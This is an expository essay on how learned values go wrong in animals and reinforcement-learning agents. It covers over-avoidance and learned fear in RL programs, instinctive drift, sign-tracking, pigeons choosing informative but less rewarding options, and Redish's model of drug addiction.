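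Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, cites a study by Amy Dittmar and Ran Duchin, which found that senior managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered similar shocks later borrowed and invested less. That fits the hot stove effect, but these managers may also have learned something true about debt.

### When avoidance is the right choice

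Sensible behaviour can still produce a biased estimate. Denrell points out that it makes little sense to keep sampling an option up to a fixed number of times once it looks much worse than the others. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter, also explains that even a rational procedure can show the bias.

Whether another try is worthwhile depends on how often the learner could use what it finds out. Suppose that after a bad experience it gives an option a 20% chance of being worth +1 per use and an 80% chance of being worth −1, and that one more try would show which is true. The try loses 0.6 on average, but it gains an average of 0.2 on every later occasion, because the learner will keep using the option if it turns out to be good. The try is therefore worthwhile if more than three later occasions remain. If the bad version is worth −100 instead of −1, more than 399 must remain. A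 learner may therefore be right to avoid something that seems deadly, even if it has little evidence and the thing is actually safe.

Avoidance becomes over-avoidance when the learner does not test its belief, even though testing would involve little risk or effort and the learner would have many chances to use the result.

### Programs with a learned fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) was the first well-known attempt to give a deep learning program a fear of its own. It addressed the opposite fault, in which a DQN keeps returning to disasters it has already learned to avoid. Once the DQN avoids them, it collects no new examples of them, and the old ones become a tiny share of its training data. In a table, the low values of the dangerous states would stay the same, but a DQN computes all its values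 from the same weights, so those low values drift upwards until it tries the dangerous states again.

Lipton and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the fear model, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. They multiplied this probability by a constant, λ, and subtracted the result from the Q-learning target. They also kept the examples of danger, which made up half of every batch used to train the fear model, however rare disasters had become.

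In one simple test game, a player earns more the higher it stands on a hill but dies if it goes over the top. An ordinary DQN learned to stop in time, but with further training it began always walking uphill. A DQN with the fear penalty stopped dying within 14 runs. The penalty also raised scores on three Atari games, although in Seaquest the program lost lives about as often as without it.

Lipton and colleagues proved that an accurate fear model reduces average reward per step by at most λ × ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε is the largest probability that the best policy, or way of behaving, is in the danger zone. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. But if the best policy spends a tenth of its time near danger and λ is 40, as in the hill game, the bound is 4. That is more than the maximum reward per step, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. The proof covers exactly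 the cases in which over-avoidance would lose little reward. If a danger disappeared, the program would also keep learning to fear it from the stored examples.

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent to fear a danger before encountering it. They trained a memory network on 38 short sequences that led towards the danger and 38 that did not. The agent then had to find a goal along a simulated pavement, where stepping into the road ended the episode without a penalty. It received a negative reward whenever the similarity between its last few steps and a dangerous sequence passed a set threshold.

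At the lowest threshold, 0.25, the agent was penalised for even a loose resemblance. Sanchez and colleagues report that this kept the agent safer but severely limited what it could do, and they compare the result to generalised anxiety. At the highest threshold, 0.95, the agent found the goal more often and took more risks. Episodes lasted an average of 129 steps at the lowest threshold and 108 at the highest, out of a possible 150.

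The evidence for this trade-off is weak. The agents lasted longest at the middle threshold, at 135 steps, but each version was run only five times. At every threshold, the average reward from the task itself was 0.001 or less, compared with 0.769 for earlier methods that started from a known good policy. The experiment shows that a learned penalty can change how an agent moves, but it provides little evidence of how much useful work excessive fear prevents.

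An older version, which compared single images instead of sequences, failed because it penalised the agent almost constantly. The longer the agent stayed alive, the more penalties it received, so its best response was to end the episode by walking into the danger. Its episodes lasted only 61 steps.

### Avoidance that outlasted its cause

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used actor-critic agents in small grid worlds to test what happens when the reason for avoidance goes away. In one world, a corridor between strips of lava led to a valuable goal, and an open path of equal length led to a goal worth 15% as much. To produce something like anxiety, Prasad penalised the agents for having threats in view.

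Prasad trained 30 agents at each of four penalty levels, each from a different random seed. Agents with no penalty chose the valuable goal 73% of the time. As the penalty rose, this fell to 43%, 20%, 10% and 0%. In a further test with ten seeds, penalties of the same size that did not depend on the threats produced little or no avoidance. A second world, meant to resemble post-traumatic stress, had a shock on the short route to the goal and none on a long detour.

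Prasad then took five severely affected agents from each world and trained them further without the penalty or shock. On average, they chose the route they had learned to avoid 20% of the time, with a margin of error of 39 percentage points. The figures would be exactly the same if one agent had recovered completely and the other four had not recovered at all. Agents that had learned to linger on a tile for a bonus, however, stopped lingering once the bonus ended. They were on the tile when the bonus failed to arrive, so they could learn that it was gone. The avoiders were still taking the safe route for its small reward, so they had no chance to find out that the other route had changed.

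Adding a reward on the feared route did not help either, because an agent that avoided the route never received it. Prasad instead penalised the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero. This is a form of response prevention, like the sheet of glass that kept Solomon's dogs from jumping. Afterwards, in the original worlds, the agents chose the feared route 93% of the time in the lava world (15 seeds) and 90% in the shock world (10 seeds).

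The difference between treating the agents and only removing the cause is large, though the comparison groups had only five agents each. The treated agents in the lava world also chose the corridor more often than agents that had never been anxious. Exposure may have taught them to prefer it, or the extra training may have improved their play. Prasad could not repeat the anxiety result in a three-dimensional world, where even the untreated agents always took the safe route. Prasad describes all these conditions as analogies that nobody has yet checked against the behaviour of people or animals.

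### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic starting values | Several tries of every bad option | One of those tries may be disastrous |
| Forced sampling | A share of all choices, for as long as it lasts | The learner keeps meeting real dangers |
| Information about untaken options | Whatever it takes to observe them | The information may be missing or misleading |
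| Exposure | Extra training and supervision | The danger may still be there |

Optimistic starting values are the reverse of the pessimism that designers use in offline learning. Suppose the learner in the first example begins as though it had already received one reward of +5 from the risky option. Its chance of ever giving up on that option falls from 54% to under 3%. But if the option is the bad one, which yields +1 or −3, the learner takes it about seven times before stopping, instead of two or three. The optimism also wears off, so it would not have helped Prasad's agents, which had already learned to avoid the danger by the time it went away.

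Forced sampling works later on, but its results depend heavily on the environment. Prasad also tested agents that earned a bonus for novelty. In the world with the corridor, they always went for the valuable goal. In another world, they wandered into the lava so often while exploring that they reached the goal on only 6% of attempts, while ordinary agents always reached it. *Hot Stove Effect* notes that for people, forced sampling often comes from others, as when a friend suggests something or a boss insists on it.

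Information about untaken options avoids this danger because the learner need not take the risk. It raised accuracy among the beekeepers, although they did not earn significantly more, partly because a few harvested nearly everything. Even partial information can help. In *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, Hayes, Young and colleagues gave 174 adults a similar task, and about a third fell into the trap. Nearly 40% of those who then watched a player use the correct rule, without seeing what that player earned, found the rule themselves. Of those who watched a player who shared their mistaken rule, 93% kept it. Most other attempts to free people from such traps have failed, including several that *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) had predicted would work.

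Exposure is the strongest of the four methods against established avoidance, because it acts on the avoidance directly. It also needs someone who knows more than the learner. Prasad knew that the penalty was gone and that an agent could get through the corridor alive. If the corridor had still been deadly, the same training would have pushed the agents into it. When a mistake could be fatal, it is therefore better to look for information first and use exposure only once there is independent evidence that the danger has passed.

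## Why do animals pursue signals at the cost of food?

An animal that avoids a harmless thing never learns that it is harmless. But animals also persist in habits that lose them food, even though they experience the loss every day. Some handle a token instead of trading it for food, or prefer an option for its clearer signal even though it provides less food. In most of these cases the signal accurately predicts food, but it also prompts behaviour that delays the food or reduces the amount.

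### Tokens that animals would not let go

Keller and Marian Breland, who had worked with Skinner, trained animals for zoos, fairs and television advertisements. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly successfully. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes the failures.

One raccoon earned food by dropping a coin into a metal box. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes, and dipped them into the box without releasing them. It rubbed the coins more and more, even though this earned no food.

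Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a bank, usually four or five for each reward. They worked quickly at first. After weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, root at it, toss it in the air and drop it again. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and no longer earned enough food for the day. The problem got worse when the pigs were hungrier.

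The Brelands called this instinctive drift. In their view, learned behaviour gives way over time to the animal's inborn ways of getting food. Pigs root for food, and raccoons can remove a crayfish's shell by rubbing it. The Brelands considered these cases a "clear and utter failure of conditioning theory", but Pavlovian learning can explain part of what they saw. Each coin came before food, so the pig could learn to treat the coin like food. This would explain why the rooting appeared only after long training and why hunger increased it.

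Pairing with food can't be the whole explanation, though. Chickens learned to peck plastic capsules off a slide for food and had no trouble while the capsules lay still. Once the capsules came rolling down the slide, at least a fifth of the birds began to drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor, so the movement evidently mattered too. The Brelands chose their examples from a large number of failures and ran no comparison groups, so their report is better evidence that misbehaviour happens than of its cause.

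### When pecking cancels the food

If a small light regularly comes on before grain arrives, most pigeons start pecking the light, even though the grain comes whether or not they peck. Psychologists call this sign-tracking, which means approaching and handling a signal as though it were the reward.

In 1969 David and Harriet Williams added a penalty. Pecking the light switched it off and cancelled the grain, so a pigeon could get all its food by not pecking. The pigeons still pecked on many trials and lost food each time. Later experiments with this omission procedure generally found that the penalty reduces pecking but does not eliminate it.

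The light seems to draw these pecks directly, through its learned connection with grain. Conditioned reinforcement does not explain them, because a peck produced neither food nor a signal of food. A simple model shows why the pecking can continue. Suppose the light's value follows the share of trials that end in food, and the chance of a peck equals that value. If the bird stopped pecking, grain would always follow the light, so the light's value would rise and the pecking would resume, whereas constant pecking would prevent all food and lower the value. The value balances at 0.5, where the bird pecks on half the trials and loses half its food.

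A learner that compared the results of its own actions would do better, since grain comes only when it waits instead of pecking. The omission experiments therefore suggest that a signal's learned value can both reward actions that produce the signal and draw the animal towards the signal regardless of the result.

### Rats that go to the signal and rats that go to the food

Rats differ widely in how strongly a signal attracts them. In the usual test, a lit lever slides into the box for eight seconds, then a food pellet arrives regardless of what the rat does. Sign-trackers approach and handle the lever, while goal-trackers go to where the food will arrive (Campus, Covelo and colleagues, 2019, *The paraventricular thalamus is a critical mediator of top-down control*). Both kinds have learned that the lever precedes food.

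Researchers score each rat from −1 (a pure goal-tracker) to +1 (a pure sign-tracker) by averaging three comparisons between the lever and the food cup. Suppose a rat touches the lever on 80% of trials and enters the cup on 20%, a difference of 0.6. It makes 60 lever contacts and 20 cup entries, and the difference divided by the total is 0.5. It reaches the lever after two seconds and the cup after six, and the four-second difference divided by the eight seconds available is 0.5. The average is 0.53, just above the usual cut-off of 0.5 for a sign-tracker.

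In *Incentive salience attribution, "sensation-seeking" and "novelty-seeking" are independent traits*, Hughson, Horvath and colleagues (2019) scored 1,598 heterogeneous stock rats, a genetically varied population bred from eight inbred strains. They counted 610 sign-trackers, 463 goal-trackers and 525 rats in between, and females leaned more towards sign-tracking than males. *Genetic Loci Influencing Cue-Reactivity in Heterogeneous Stock Rats* (2025) estimates that genetic differences account for 5% to 22% of the variation, depending on the measure.

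*Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* (Meyer, Lovic and colleagues, 2012) lists three properties of a signal that has become an incentive: it attracts the animal, the animal wants it for its own sake, and it can spur the animal to act. Sign-tracking shows the attraction. To find out whether rats want the lever itself, researchers use a new-response test like the one with the sucrose sound.

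King, Tripi and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits*, gave this test to 1,528 heterogeneous stock rats. They removed the food cup and put the lever between two holes in the wall. When a rat poked its nose into one hole, the lever came out for three seconds. Pokes into the other hole did nothing, and no food came during the 40-minute session. The rats poked much more into the hole that produced the lever. Sign-trackers had the largest difference in pokes between the two holes and made the lever come out most often.

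Hughson and colleagues ran nearly the same test, and rats averaged 97 pokes into the working hole and 40 into the other, a large difference of 1.22 standard deviations. Neither test included a second lever that had never preceded food, so rats may have made some of the extra pokes simply because they like to make something move. The experiment with two sounds had ruled out that possibility.

The better of two tests links sign-tracking only weakly to wanting the lever. In the test by King and colleagues, the sign-tracking score explained 38% of the variation among males, and 48% among females, in how often a rat pressed the lever each time it came out. But pressing the lever is almost the same behaviour that the score measures. Extra nose pokes are a better test of reward, and the score explained less than 7% of the variation in them among the rats that Hughson and colleagues tested. They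 argue that nose pokes understate the lever's value for sign-trackers, which spend time on the lever that they could have spent poking. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much stronger the true link is.

Researchers can change a lever's attraction without changing a rat's appetite. Campus and colleagues used a drug to activate neurons that run from the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, to the paraventricular thalamus, deeper inside it. Sign-trackers then approached the lever less. The treated sign-trackers had differed somewhat from their comparison group beforehand, but only the treated rats changed. When the drug instead inhibited the same pathway in goal-trackers, their scores moved towards sign-tracking. All the rats kept eating all their pellets, so sign-tracking in this task takes effort but loses no food.

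### Choosing less food with a better signal

Pigeons give up a great deal of food in an experiment that Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall published in 2010. Eight hungry pigeons chose between two white keys with a single peck. The chosen key then changed colour for ten seconds, and the trial ended with or without food. The colours varied from bird to bird, but the arrangement was always like this:

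| Option | Colour | How often it appeared | Food afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Red | 20% of choices | Always |
| Informative | Green | 80% of choices | Never |
| Uninformative | Blue | 20% of choices | Half the time |
| Uninformative | Yellow | 80% of choices | Half the time |

A pigeon gets food about 20 times in 100 choices of the informative option and 50 times in 100 choices of the other. Always choosing the informative option therefore loses 30 meals per 100 choices, or 60% of the food available. By the twelfth session the pigeons chose it 96.9% of the time, which gives about 21 meals per 100 choices, a loss of 29.

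Every bird experienced each option at least 20 times per session, because two-thirds of the trials offered only one key. The hot stove effect, in which a learner underrates whatever it has stopped trying, therefore cannot explain the birds' preference for the informative option. When the experimenters swapped the sides, the birds followed that option and ended up choosing it 87.5% of the time.

Stagner and Zentall then made red and green uninformative by following each with food 20% of the time. The option still gave food at the same overall rate, but the pigeons now chose it only 12% of the time. So they could tell 20% from 50%, and the informative colours had drawn them to the worse option.

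The preference also appears in other versions of the experiment. *When Good News Leads to Bad Choices*, a 2016 review by Margaret McDevitt and colleagues, credits Kendall with first showing that pigeons will sometimes choose an option that gives food half the time over one that gives food every time, even though the delay to food is the same for both.

### Learned value and the missing half of the explanation

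Red always precedes food, so the obvious explanation is that it has become a strong conditioned reinforcer and rewards the peck that produced it. But the same peck produces green four times as often, and green should act as a punisher.

An ordinary TD learner would weigh the two correctly. Without discounting, it would value the informative option at 0.2. Red raises this to 1, a prediction error of +0.8, and green lowers it to 0, an error of −0.2. Red appears on a fifth of choices and green on the rest, so the average gain is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the average loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. These cancel, so the option stays at 0.2 and the learner chooses the other one, worth 0.5.

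For conditioned reinforcement to explain the pigeons' choice, green must count for less than it should. Suppose the errors that green causes have only k times their normal effect. The value of the informative option then settles at

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8k)

This is 0.2 when k is 1, 0.5 when k is 0.25, and about 0.71 when k is 0.1. So the pigeons should prefer the informative option only if they discount the bad signal by more than three-quarters. They must also give full weight to the times when no food follows blue or yellow, or the same discounting would raise the value of the other option just as much.

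If k is zero, the informative option is worth 1 no matter how rarely red appears. A pigeon would then be indifferent between a signalled 50% chance of food and certain food, which is close to what several experimenters have found. A k of zero would not explain a preference for the 50% option.

Zentall attributes the preference to contrast, meaning that red is attractive because it is so much better than what the bird expected when it pecked. In a commentary, Pisklak, McDevitt and Dunn question this use of the term and object that Zentall's account fails to build on a very similar earlier explanation. Another problem is that the contrasts cancel out on average, because a rise from 20% to 100% is four times as large as a fall from 20% to zero but happens a quarter as often. The theory must still explain why the bird gives less weight to the falls.

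### Do animals want the information?

Perhaps animals dislike uncertainty and find any signal that ends it rewarding. The idea goes back to L. B. Wyckoff's experiments in the early 1950s, in which pigeons pecked a white key. Periods when pecking earned food alternated unpredictably with periods when it did not. Stepping on a pedal turned the key red in the good periods and green in the bad ones, but had no effect on the food. The pigeons readily learned to step on the pedal. Monkeys also choose to find out early how much water they will get, and will give up some water to do so.

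Pigeons prefer a signal about food more strongly when food is rare, and the amount of information in the signal does not explain why. In 1999 K. L. Roper and Zentall tested pigeons with two options that gave food equally often, only one of which signaled whether food was coming. The birds chose the informative option 98% of the time when the chance of food was 12.5%, but only 68% of the time when it was 87.5%. The signal carries about 0.54 bits of information in both cases. If the birds wanted only information, their preference would be the same at both chances and strongest at 50%, where the signal carries one bit. A theory based on good news predicts the difference, because a signal for certain food improves the bird's prospects much more when food is rare.

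Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues (2022), in *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, separated the effects of signals for food and signals for no food by removing one at a time. Twenty-four male rats chose between two levers that each delivered food half the time, after ten seconds. One lever gave no information about the outcome. The other produced different signals for food and no food, and these signals varied across three groups of eight.

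| Sound before food | Sound before no food | Choice of the informative lever in the last three sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 99.8% |
| Yes | No, silence | 98.8% |
| No, silence | Yes | 90% |

The third group came to prefer the informative lever strongly, but took longer to do so than the others. If rats wanted only information, removing either sound should have made no difference, since silence is just as informative. If they worked only for a sound that signals food, the third group should have had no preference.

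Conditioned reinforcement can still account for this if silence became a signal of food, and the rats' behaviour suggests that it did. In the third group, they spent 1.76 of the ten seconds with their heads in the food tray during silence, compared with 0.70 during the sound for no food. Animals also learn more slowly when the signal for food is the absence of something, which would explain the delay. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that information probably plays some part alongside conditioned reinforcement, but their results can be explained without it. Any informative option must let the animal tell the good outcome from the bad one, so this design cannot remove good news entirely.

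These rats also gave up no food, because both levers provided the same amount. Rats are less willing than birds to give up food for signals. Pigeons and starlings have preferred an informative option that gave 80% less food, while rats have accepted losses of about 20% in some experiments and refused any loss in others.

### Closer to food

Fantino's delay-reduction theory offers a third explanation, that a signal rewards behaviour to the extent that it means a shorter wait for food. In Stagner and Zentall's experiment, each trial took about 20 seconds, with ten seconds of colour and a ten-second gap. A bird that always chose the informative option would wait an average of 90 seconds for food from the moment of choice (four failed trials of 20 seconds, then ten seconds of red). That wait fell to ten seconds when red appeared and rose to 110 when green appeared. With the other option, the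 average wait was 30 seconds both before and after the colour appeared.

So red cut the expected wait by 80 seconds, and nothing in the better option cut it at all. But four increases of 20 seconds cancel one reduction of 80, just as the errors cancelled in the TD calculation. Delay reduction, like the TD account, therefore explains the choice only if bad news is ignored.

The theory also depends on time. If red lasted only an instant, it would signal almost no remaining wait, and animals should choose the option with more food. Paul Cunningham and Timothy Shahan found in 2019 that rats choose the option with less food when the delay to food is long enough, which fits a theory based on time better than one based only on the probability of food. Ajuwon and colleagues list Cunningham and Shahan's model among several accounts of how the signal for food gains its value, but lack the data to choose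 between them.

### Why bad news deters so little

All the explanations based on good news work only if the signal for no food is a weak punisher. It may be weak partly because animals learn more from an event than from its absence, as many learning theories assume. A signal would then gain value faster when food follows it than it would lose value when nothing does. Pigeons may also stop paying attention to green once they recognise it, and so fail to connect the wait without food to the peck that led to it. With blue or yellow they have to keep watching, and they notice every time the food doesn't come.

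Laude, Stagner and Zentall proposed in 2014 that the signal for no food deters pigeons at first but loses this effect with training. That would also explain why more experience doesn't correct the preference. In rats, the signal seems to keep more of its deterrent effect, which may be why they refuse large losses of food.

Ajuwon and colleagues describe another explanation, from the study of foraging. An animal that learns its prey has escaped can give up the chase and look for something else. It wastes no more time on that prey, so there would have been little selection for counting the time after learning of a failure. In the laboratory the bird cannot leave, so it loses the ten seconds of green, but its rule leaves them out.

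### Pacing towards an empty place

Zoo and farm animals often pace the same route for hours, chew bars or suck objects that give no milk. *Models of conditioned reinforcement and abnormal behaviour in captive animals* (Vinken, Lidfors and colleagues, 2023) uses three computer simulations to show how learned value could contribute to these behaviours. The simulations use the A-learning model and add inborn tendencies and motivation, such as hunger, to the learned value of each response.

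In the first simulation, an animal lives in an enclosure with only two places. Food worth 20 arrives at place 0 every 50 steps, and never at place 1. Each move carries a penalty of 0.05, and staying put carries none, so the best policy is to wait at place 0. But the animal has an inborn tendency to move, as a wide-ranging predator might, and it soon wanders to place 1.

When the simulated animal returns to place 0, it sometimes finds food. Place 1 came just before that food, so it gains value as a signal. That value rewards the next move from place 0 to place 1, so the animal returns more often and sometimes finds food again. It ends up pacing between the two places, even though place 1 has never contained any food. The penalty for moving does little to stop this, because moving at every step between feedings subtracts only 2.5 in total, an eighth of what the food is worth.

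In the simulation by Vinken and colleagues, much less pacing developed without the inborn tendency to move, and somewhat less developed without conditioned reinforcement. The difference was clearest when they made the enclosure larger. Simulated animals that were already pacing kept to the old route and rarely entered the new places, while those that had three places from the start visited the two empty ones equally often. When the simulation left out conditioned reinforcement, a larger enclosure did break up the old route.

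The second simulation concerns signals that come long before food. A signal, S3, is followed by five repetitions of another, S2, and then by S1, when a response earns food worth 10. Responses to S2 and S3 achieve nothing and carry a penalty of 1 each, yet the animal learns to make them, provided it has an inborn tendency to respond. If S3 instead lasts for five steps and S2 for 100, responding throughout S2 could bring a total penalty of up to 100, and the animal learns to wait quietly during S2. It still responds to S3, because S2 has gained value and reinforces the responses that come before it. An observer would see a burst of activity followed by a long calm and might never connect the activity with food. Farmed mink that start to move about at the first sounds of the food truck may be an example.

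In the third simulation, hunger outlasts the meal. The animal is ready to feed for 50 steps, but food is present only for the first five. Another object shares a feature with the food, as a bar might feel like something to chew, and the animal keeps directing some feeding behaviour at it indefinitely. Conditioned reinforcement partly corrects this. A simulated animal without it responded to the object about as much when hungry, and was worse at leaving it alone when not hungry. The misdirected feeding comes mainly from the inborn tendency and the object's resemblance to food.

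Vinken and colleagues match these simulations to real animals only qualitatively. Pigs do chew chains and bars more when farmers restrict their feeding times, carnivores with large natural ranges are especially prone to pacing, and a better enclosure often fails to stop the pacing. Other theories attribute some of the same facts to stress, changes in the brain, or relief that the behaviour itself provides. The simulations also start with a tendency to move or feed, so they explain how learning strengthens such behaviour better than why it begins. They make the testable predictions that pacing routes should usually include the feeding place and that an animal should go round an obstacle and keep pacing.

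### An error, or a sound rule in the wrong place?

Ajuwon and colleagues prefer to call the birds' choices "paradoxical" rather than "suboptimal", because "suboptimal" suggests that the underlying mechanism is a bad one. In the wild, something that reliably comes before food is often the food itself or close to it, so a pig that roots at such things will usually eat sooner. Animals that move about also find more food in a forest than in a cage.

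This defence is reasonable, but it does not fit every case equally well. Suppose Stagner and Zentall's pigeons could have left as soon as green appeared. The informative option would then take ten seconds on only one choice in five, or two seconds on average, plus the gap before the next choice. If that gap is t seconds, the informative option yields more food per second only when

0.2 / (t + 2) > 0.5 / (t + 10)

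which holds when t is less than about 3.3 seconds. With the ten-second gap in the experiment, the pigeons would have got less food from the informative option even if they had been free to leave. For the rule to be sound, the next opportunity must come almost at once, or the animal must have some other good use for the time. Whether that is common in the wild is a question about how pigeons feed, and choice experiments in a box cannot answer it.

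Wherever the rule comes from, animals keep following it when it loses them food. The pigeons sampled both options in every session and still preferred the one that fed them less, and the pigs became slower the longer they worked. But the pigeons' preference depended on an accurate signal. Once red no longer meant certain food, they switched to the option that fed them more.

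## Is drug addiction a learned value that cannot stop growing?

The pigeons gave up food for a red light only while red reliably signaled food. People with a drug addiction may go on seeking the drug for years, even when this harms their health, work and finances, and a familiar street corner can be enough to start them looking for it. In 2004 the neuroscientist A. David Redish proposed that drugs defeat the mechanism that normally stops a learned value from growing. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) calls the definition of addiction elusive and notes that early accounts, which blamed a lack of will, did not lead to reliable treatments.

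### Working for a light

Second-order schedules can keep animals working a long time for a drug. In a 1977 experiment by Roger Kelleher and Steven Goldberg, which Behaviorist Book Club summarises, squirrel monkeys pressed a key for cocaine or food. The first press after each five-minute interval turned on a light for two seconds. Every tenth completed interval also brought the reward, so each reward took at least 50 minutes. When the light was used, the monkeys pressed faster and faster towards the end of each interval.

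*Incentive Cocaine-Seeking Habits and Their Compulsive Manifestation Emerge After a Downregulation* (2025) describes an experiment with rats. For three days, every press on a lever brought an injection of cocaine. Then only the first press after a set interval brought one, and the interval rose in steps from 1 minute to 15. In the last 21 sessions, every tenth press during the 15 minutes turned on the cue for the drug. A rat that pressed 200 times would see the cue 20 times before receiving a single injection. The first 15 minutes of a session are the most informative, because cocaine makes rats more active and the rat has not yet had any that day.

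Ranaldi and Roberts measured how much the cue increases the work a rat will do for cocaine. They raised the number of responses required per injection every day until a rat took no more than four injections. Rats on a second-order schedule made about four times as many responses for each injection as rats on a plain schedule. In a second experiment, with seven rats, they stopped the cocaine, and the rats responded more when the cue was present than when it was absent.

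Like Bugelski's clicking lever, that extinction test cannot show that the cue is a reward, but a new-response test can. In *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections*, Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar (2011) let rats poke their noses into a hole for cocaine, which always came with a visual cue. They then gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue. After 24 cocaine sessions, but not after three, the rats pressed this lever more than one that did nothing. In *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience*, Villaruel and Chaudhri (2016) ran a similar test with a lever that had preceded alcohol. The lever reinforced nose pokes in sign-trackers but not in goal-trackers.

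Taking a drug and working for its signals also seem to depend partly on different brain circuits. Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region that helps attach value to signals, readily learned to inject cocaine when each response brought a dose. But they had great difficulty learning to work for it under a second-order schedule, even though they had experienced more pairings of light and cocaine than healthy rats.

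However, the cue does not always make an animal respond more. *Second order stimuli do not always increase overall response rate* (2004) recommends removing the cue and measuring both how much the animal responds and when. A cue might change the timing of responses without changing their number.

### An error that prediction cannot cancel

An ordinary reward stops teaching once the learner fully expects it, because the TD error falls to zero. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, assumes that cocaine is different because it raises dopamine chemically, however well the learner has predicted it. If dopamine carries the error, the drug produces a positive error at every dose. For a step that leads to the drug, Redish writes

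δ = max{γ^d × [R(next) + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D}

Here d is the delay, R is the ordinary part of the drug's reward, and D is the surge that prediction cannot cancel. The error is the larger of the two quantities in the braces, so it never falls below D. Steps that do not lead to the drug have the usual TD error.

The table compares food with a drug whose ordinary reward is the same size. It uses Redish's settings of 1 for R and 0.025 for D, with a learning rate of 0.5, no delay and nothing of value afterwards.

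| Times received | Value of the situation before food | Value of the situation before the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.18 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 7.18 |

The two are almost the same at first. On the sixth use the drug's value passes 1. An ordinary learner would now get slightly less reward than it predicted and lower the value, but the error here stays at 0.025, so each further use adds 0.0125. After 166 uses the drug's value exceeds that of an alternative reward of 3.

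The growth comes entirely from the floor under the error. Without it, the learner would learn to expect the surge too, and the value would settle at 1.025, as if the drug were a slightly larger meal. Signals earlier in the chain cause no surge, but their values rise with the drug's. A learner with a separate value for every situation is therefore just as vulnerable to this growth as one with shared weights, although it would avoid the divergence that can occur without drugs.

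Redish uses the two parts of the reward to explain how addiction develops. People first take the drug for R, and D gradually makes their use compulsive. This can happen without the brain becoming more sensitive to dopamine.

Redish thinks the values are highly unlikely to grow without limit, since the brain compensates for repeated doses. In another simulation, he multiplied every R and D by a factor that shrank by 1% with each dose. The values then stayed finite, and the simulated behaviour was similar. In the example above, the drug's value would level off just above 2, while after 100 doses food would have only 37% of its original effect. So the theory doesn't require endless growth, as long as the drug's value keeps rising relative to everything else's.

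### Does price matter less to an addicted animal?

If a drug's learned value keeps rising, a fixed cost deters its use less and less. In Redish's simulation, each 0.1 increase in cost reduced choices of a natural reward by about 15% of their number at zero cost, but reduced choices of the drug by only about 8%. The model implies that price should matter less the longer someone has used the drug, and that treatments that give people vouchers for staying off drugs should work best early in drug use.

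Drug users take less when the price rises, but Redish cites evidence that they cut back less than they would for other rewards. In the economists' theory of rational addiction, users maximise their benefit over time but give too little weight to the distant gains from quitting. Redish says this theory instead predicts about the same sensitivity to price for drugs as for other rewards. Researchers already knew that demand for drugs was relatively insensitive to price, so the stronger test is whether the insensitivity grows with use.

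Rats may also work hard for cocaine for a simpler reason: it is a stimulant. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* compares two measures of the drug's value. In one, each reward requires more presses than the last until the rat gives up. In the other, the rat chooses between rewards. Cocaine had scored much higher on the first measure, possibly because doses in quick succession made the rats press more without making the drug worth more to them. When 23 rats had to wait ten minutes after each reward, their effort for cocaine dropped to about the level for sweetened water, while their effort for the water did not change.

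Cocaine's low rank in the choice tests is hard to reconcile with Redish's model with unlimited growth, in which the drug should eventually beat any fixed alternative. Redish could reply that the rats had not had enough cocaine. That is possible, but unless he specifies how much is enough, he could defend the model this way against almost any result.

### Blocking with cocaine and nicotine

Redish's model implies that cocaine should prevent blocking. Even when a tone fully predicted the drug, the drug would still produce a prediction error, so a light added to the tone would gain value.

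In *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in rats that injected themselves with cocaine and found blocking. This is the most direct evidence against the model, but it is weaker if D is small. With Redish's own settings, the surge is one-fortieth of the ordinary reward, so after ten pairings the added light would have gained only about 0.125, which an experimenter could easily mistake for complete blocking. The result rules out a large surge that prediction cannot cancel, but detecting a small one might take hundreds of pairings.

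Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argue that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but tends to reduce the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases their bursts. This makes nicotine worth testing, but it does not rescue Redish's original model, which he built on assumptions about cocaine.

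The experiment used 134 male rats. Some received food, and the others received nicotine through a tube into a vein. For ten days, half of each group got the reward together with a first cue, while the rest got the cue and the reward at separate times. A second cue then accompanied the reward for four days. Finally, the rats could press a lever that produced only the second cue or another that did nothing. The table gives the average share of presses on the lever that produced the cue, where 50% would mean no preference.

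| Reward | First cue already predicted it | First cue did not predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 59% | 69% |
| Nicotine | 57% | 55% |

The rats showed blocking with food but not with nicotine. However, neither nicotine group reliably preferred the lever with the second cue, so there was no clear learning for blocking to reduce.

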